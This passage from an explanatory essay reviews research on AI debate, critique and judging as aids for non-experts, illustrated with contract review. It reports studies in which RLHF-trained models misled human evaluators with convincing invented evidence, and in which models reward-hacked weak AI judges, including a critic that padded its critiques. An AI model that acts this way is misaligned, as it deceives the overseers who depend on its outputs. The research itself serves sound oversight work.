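The gains are smaller than in Khan's experiment. Carro and colleagues balanced their groups so that about half the people began with a false general belief about the topic, which helps explain the low starting figure. Going by the percentages, about 92 people read a debate and then answered a question about the same claim. With a group that small, 58% isn't clearly better than guessing.

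Carro and colleagues also put the same claims to AI models before showing them any debate. Five commercial models, all now superseded, picked the true statement between 85% and 93% of the time. Someone who asked one of these models and accepted its answer would probably have done far better than the people who read a debate. These results give a baseline for judging debate, though they are little help to someone who doesn't know whether the model is reliable.

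Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people questions about law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language, along with an AI system to consult. Each person answered four questions, and the AI was right on three. People knew that it was usually but not always right. With its help, their accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, still below the 75% they would have scored by accepting every answer it gave.

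Half of these people first read AI-written arguments for both answers. Overall they did about as well as the others (73% against 69%, a difference that could be chance), but they did better on the questions the AI got wrong. So the benefit of reading both sides depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose reading both sides raises a person's accuracy from 30% to 50% when the AI is wrong, but lowers it from 85% to 80% when the AI is right, because a good argument for the wrong answer is sometimes convincing. Then it raises overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than one time in five.

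In a second study by Recchia and colleagues, people researched an AI's answers online and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones. It is therefore less reassuring than it sounds when someone says they have checked an AI's answer online.

### One critic instead of a debate

In a critique, which is simpler than a debate, a second model points out flaws in a piece of work and a person decides whether they are real. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained models to critique computer code. On code with naturally occurring AI errors, evaluators preferred the model's critique to a human one in 63% of cases, and the models caught more bugs than people paid to review code. The models also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that reviewers had rated "flawless".

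But the critics also reported bugs that didn't exist. Reviewers working with a critic caught about as many real bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. These reviewers could read code, so they could tell real bugs from imaginary ones, which the contract manager would find much harder.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when a critic helps AI judges assess answers to programming and logic problems. In three of five pairings of models, adding a critic reduced the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points and barely changed the share of right answers it rejected. In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the objections instead of just summarising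 them. A single critique gave nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument added no measurable improvement.

A manager with no legal training would easily meet the first condition, since almost any competent critic knows more about contracts. The second is harder to meet, because checking an objection takes some of the knowledge the manager lacks.

The critic can still be used to choose which contracts the solicitor reads. Suppose an AI drafter leaves out a vital protection in 10 of every 1,000 contracts. Each omission costs £36,000, and a solicitor's review, which costs £250, always finds it. Without a critic, the solicitor should read every contract, because each review prevents an average loss of £360. Now suppose there is a critic that wrongly flags one in ten sound contracts.

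| | Critic finds 7 of the 10 omissions | Critic finds 3 of the 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts flagged | 106 | 102 |
| Omissions left among the other contracts | 3 in 894 | 7 in 898 |
| Average loss that reviewing one of these would prevent | £121 | £281 |
| Should the solicitor review them too? | No | Yes |

With the better critic, the solicitor reads 106 contracts for £26,500 and the three omissions it misses cost £108,000, for a total of £134,500. That is well below the £250,000 cost of reviewing every contract. With the worse critic, the solicitor should still read every contract, so the critic saves nothing. The better critic's false alarms are affordable here, even though 99 of the 106 flagged contracts are sound. But a solicitor who keeps finding nothing may start to skim, just as a nurse may start to ignore sepsis alerts after too many false ones.

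### Training a model to win approval

Critics and debaters might also become better at persuading people than at being right. Developers commonly train language models to produce answers that people approve of, often using another model that imitates human ratings. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how this training affects the people who check the answers. Experienced readers had three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage, and programming students had ten minutes to judge a program.

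| Task | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, with a reward model built for the task | 41% | 65% |
| Reading, with a general reward model | 47% | 70% |
| Programming | 30% | 48% |

The training barely improved the models' accuracy. The evaluators worked at least as hard as before, but wrong answers now came with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. Some faulty programs passed every test the evaluators wrote.

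Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, re-examined the code behind these numbers and found serious flaws in the training. According to their account on ICLR Blogposts, the software cut the stories so short that at least 86% of the reading questions could not be answered. The model that scored the answers was not given the stories, so it could reward only what sounded plausible. When they supplied the full text and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the problem disappeared.

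Chandna and colleagues re-ran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the tests with people. They accept that training for approval can encourage models to mislead. Their criticism makes Wen and colleagues' figures a poor guide to how much ordinary training encourages this. But the flawed experiment resembles a situation that matters to managers, in which an AI system learns from the approval of somebody who can't tell whether it is right. A firm that adjusts its contract-drafting AI according to the manager's ratings could create the same problem.

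Similarly, *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that training on feedback raised evaluators' satisfaction and, on one benchmark, increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and statements that were true but misleading.

Adding a critic during training may help. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on maths problems and rewarded it whenever a weaker AI judge accepted its solution. The rewards kept rising while the solutions got worse. When they also trained a critic to argue against each solution, peak accuracy was only slightly higher, at about 75% compared with 73%, but the model sustained it through much more training.

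In early runs, the critic also exploited the judge's preference for longer critiques. Its critiques grew longer and longer, and it won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues stopped this by limiting critiques to 150 words, which also left less room for a good explanation.

### When two models share a blind spot

If two AI systems approve a contract, the second approval is worth less than it seems if both tend to miss the same faults. Goldman shows how to calculate its worth. Suppose half of the firm's clauses are sound, and that the first system approves 90% of sound clauses and 30% of faulty ones. Its approval makes a clause three times as likely to be sound as faulty, which is a 75% chance. Approval by a second system then multiplies these odds by

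P(second approves, given that the first did and the clause is sound) / P(second approves, given that the first did and the clause is faulty)

If the second system has the same success rates but makes its mistakes independently of the first, the ratio is 0.90 / 0.30 = 3, and the chance that the clause is sound rises to 90%. If it always gives the same verdict as the first, the ratio is 1 and the chance stays at 75%. If it approves 95% of the sound clauses that the first approved and 80% of the faulty ones, the ratio is about 1.2 and the chance rises only to 78%.

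There is little evidence on how far real models share blind spots. Carro and colleagues instructed some AI judges to hold a true belief about a debate's topic and others a false one, then had them discuss the debate in panels of seven. Discussion left accuracy roughly unchanged in panels that used a single model (51% before and 48% after), but raised it from 58% to 64% in panels that used different models. The mixed panels also had varied personas, so the mix of models may not fully explain the improvement. The experiment measured how judges influence each other, not whether two models overlook the same missing clause.

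AI graders have other weaknesses. The grading aid in the attrition study missed some of the label leakage it was told to find, and models in Epoch AI's trial preferred their own work to better work by people. Debates don't reliably fix these problems. In Carro and colleagues' tests, reading a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, from 72% to 48%. Newer graders may do better.

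### What a manager could use today

Carro and Recchia used lay judges, so their modest results are the most relevant to a non-expert manager. But in all the human debate experiments, people chose between two answers, one of which was right. A draft contract comes with no opposing answer, and its worst fault may be something it leaves out. Nobody in these experiments was a manager judging work they had commissioned and would have to live with. Critique probably transfers to organisations better than debate does, because it starts from a finished piece of work.

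The contract manager could give the draft and the firm's full instructions to a system from a different developer and ask for the most serious faults. Each objection should be short and quote the exact words it concerns. The manager can then search the contract for each quotation and discard any objection whose quotation isn't there.

Some of the remaining objections can be checked without legal knowledge. Anyone can confirm that clause 12 refers to a clause that doesn't exist, or that the draft allows 90 days for delivery when the supplier had agreed to 30. The solicitor needs to judge whether a cap on liability is enforceable, but can do so faster if the clause is already marked. To find omissions, the manager can ask the critic to list the protections such a contract normally needs and where each one appears. The solicitor should check that list once, and the firm can then reuse it.

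The firm should also test the critic before letting it decide which contracts go unread. It can reuse the planted errors it uses to test its human grader. These should include some errors the drafting system has made before, because a similar model is most likely to miss those.

Debate suits a decision with two clear options, such as whether to drop a supplier. The manager could ask the AI for the strongest case on each side, with quotations from the supplier's file, before seeing which option it recommends. If several colleagues are involved, they should write down their verdicts before they talk. When Carro and colleagues combined people's separate votes, the groups were right 43% of the time before a debate and 63% after it. Discussion after a debate did not improve individual accuracy.
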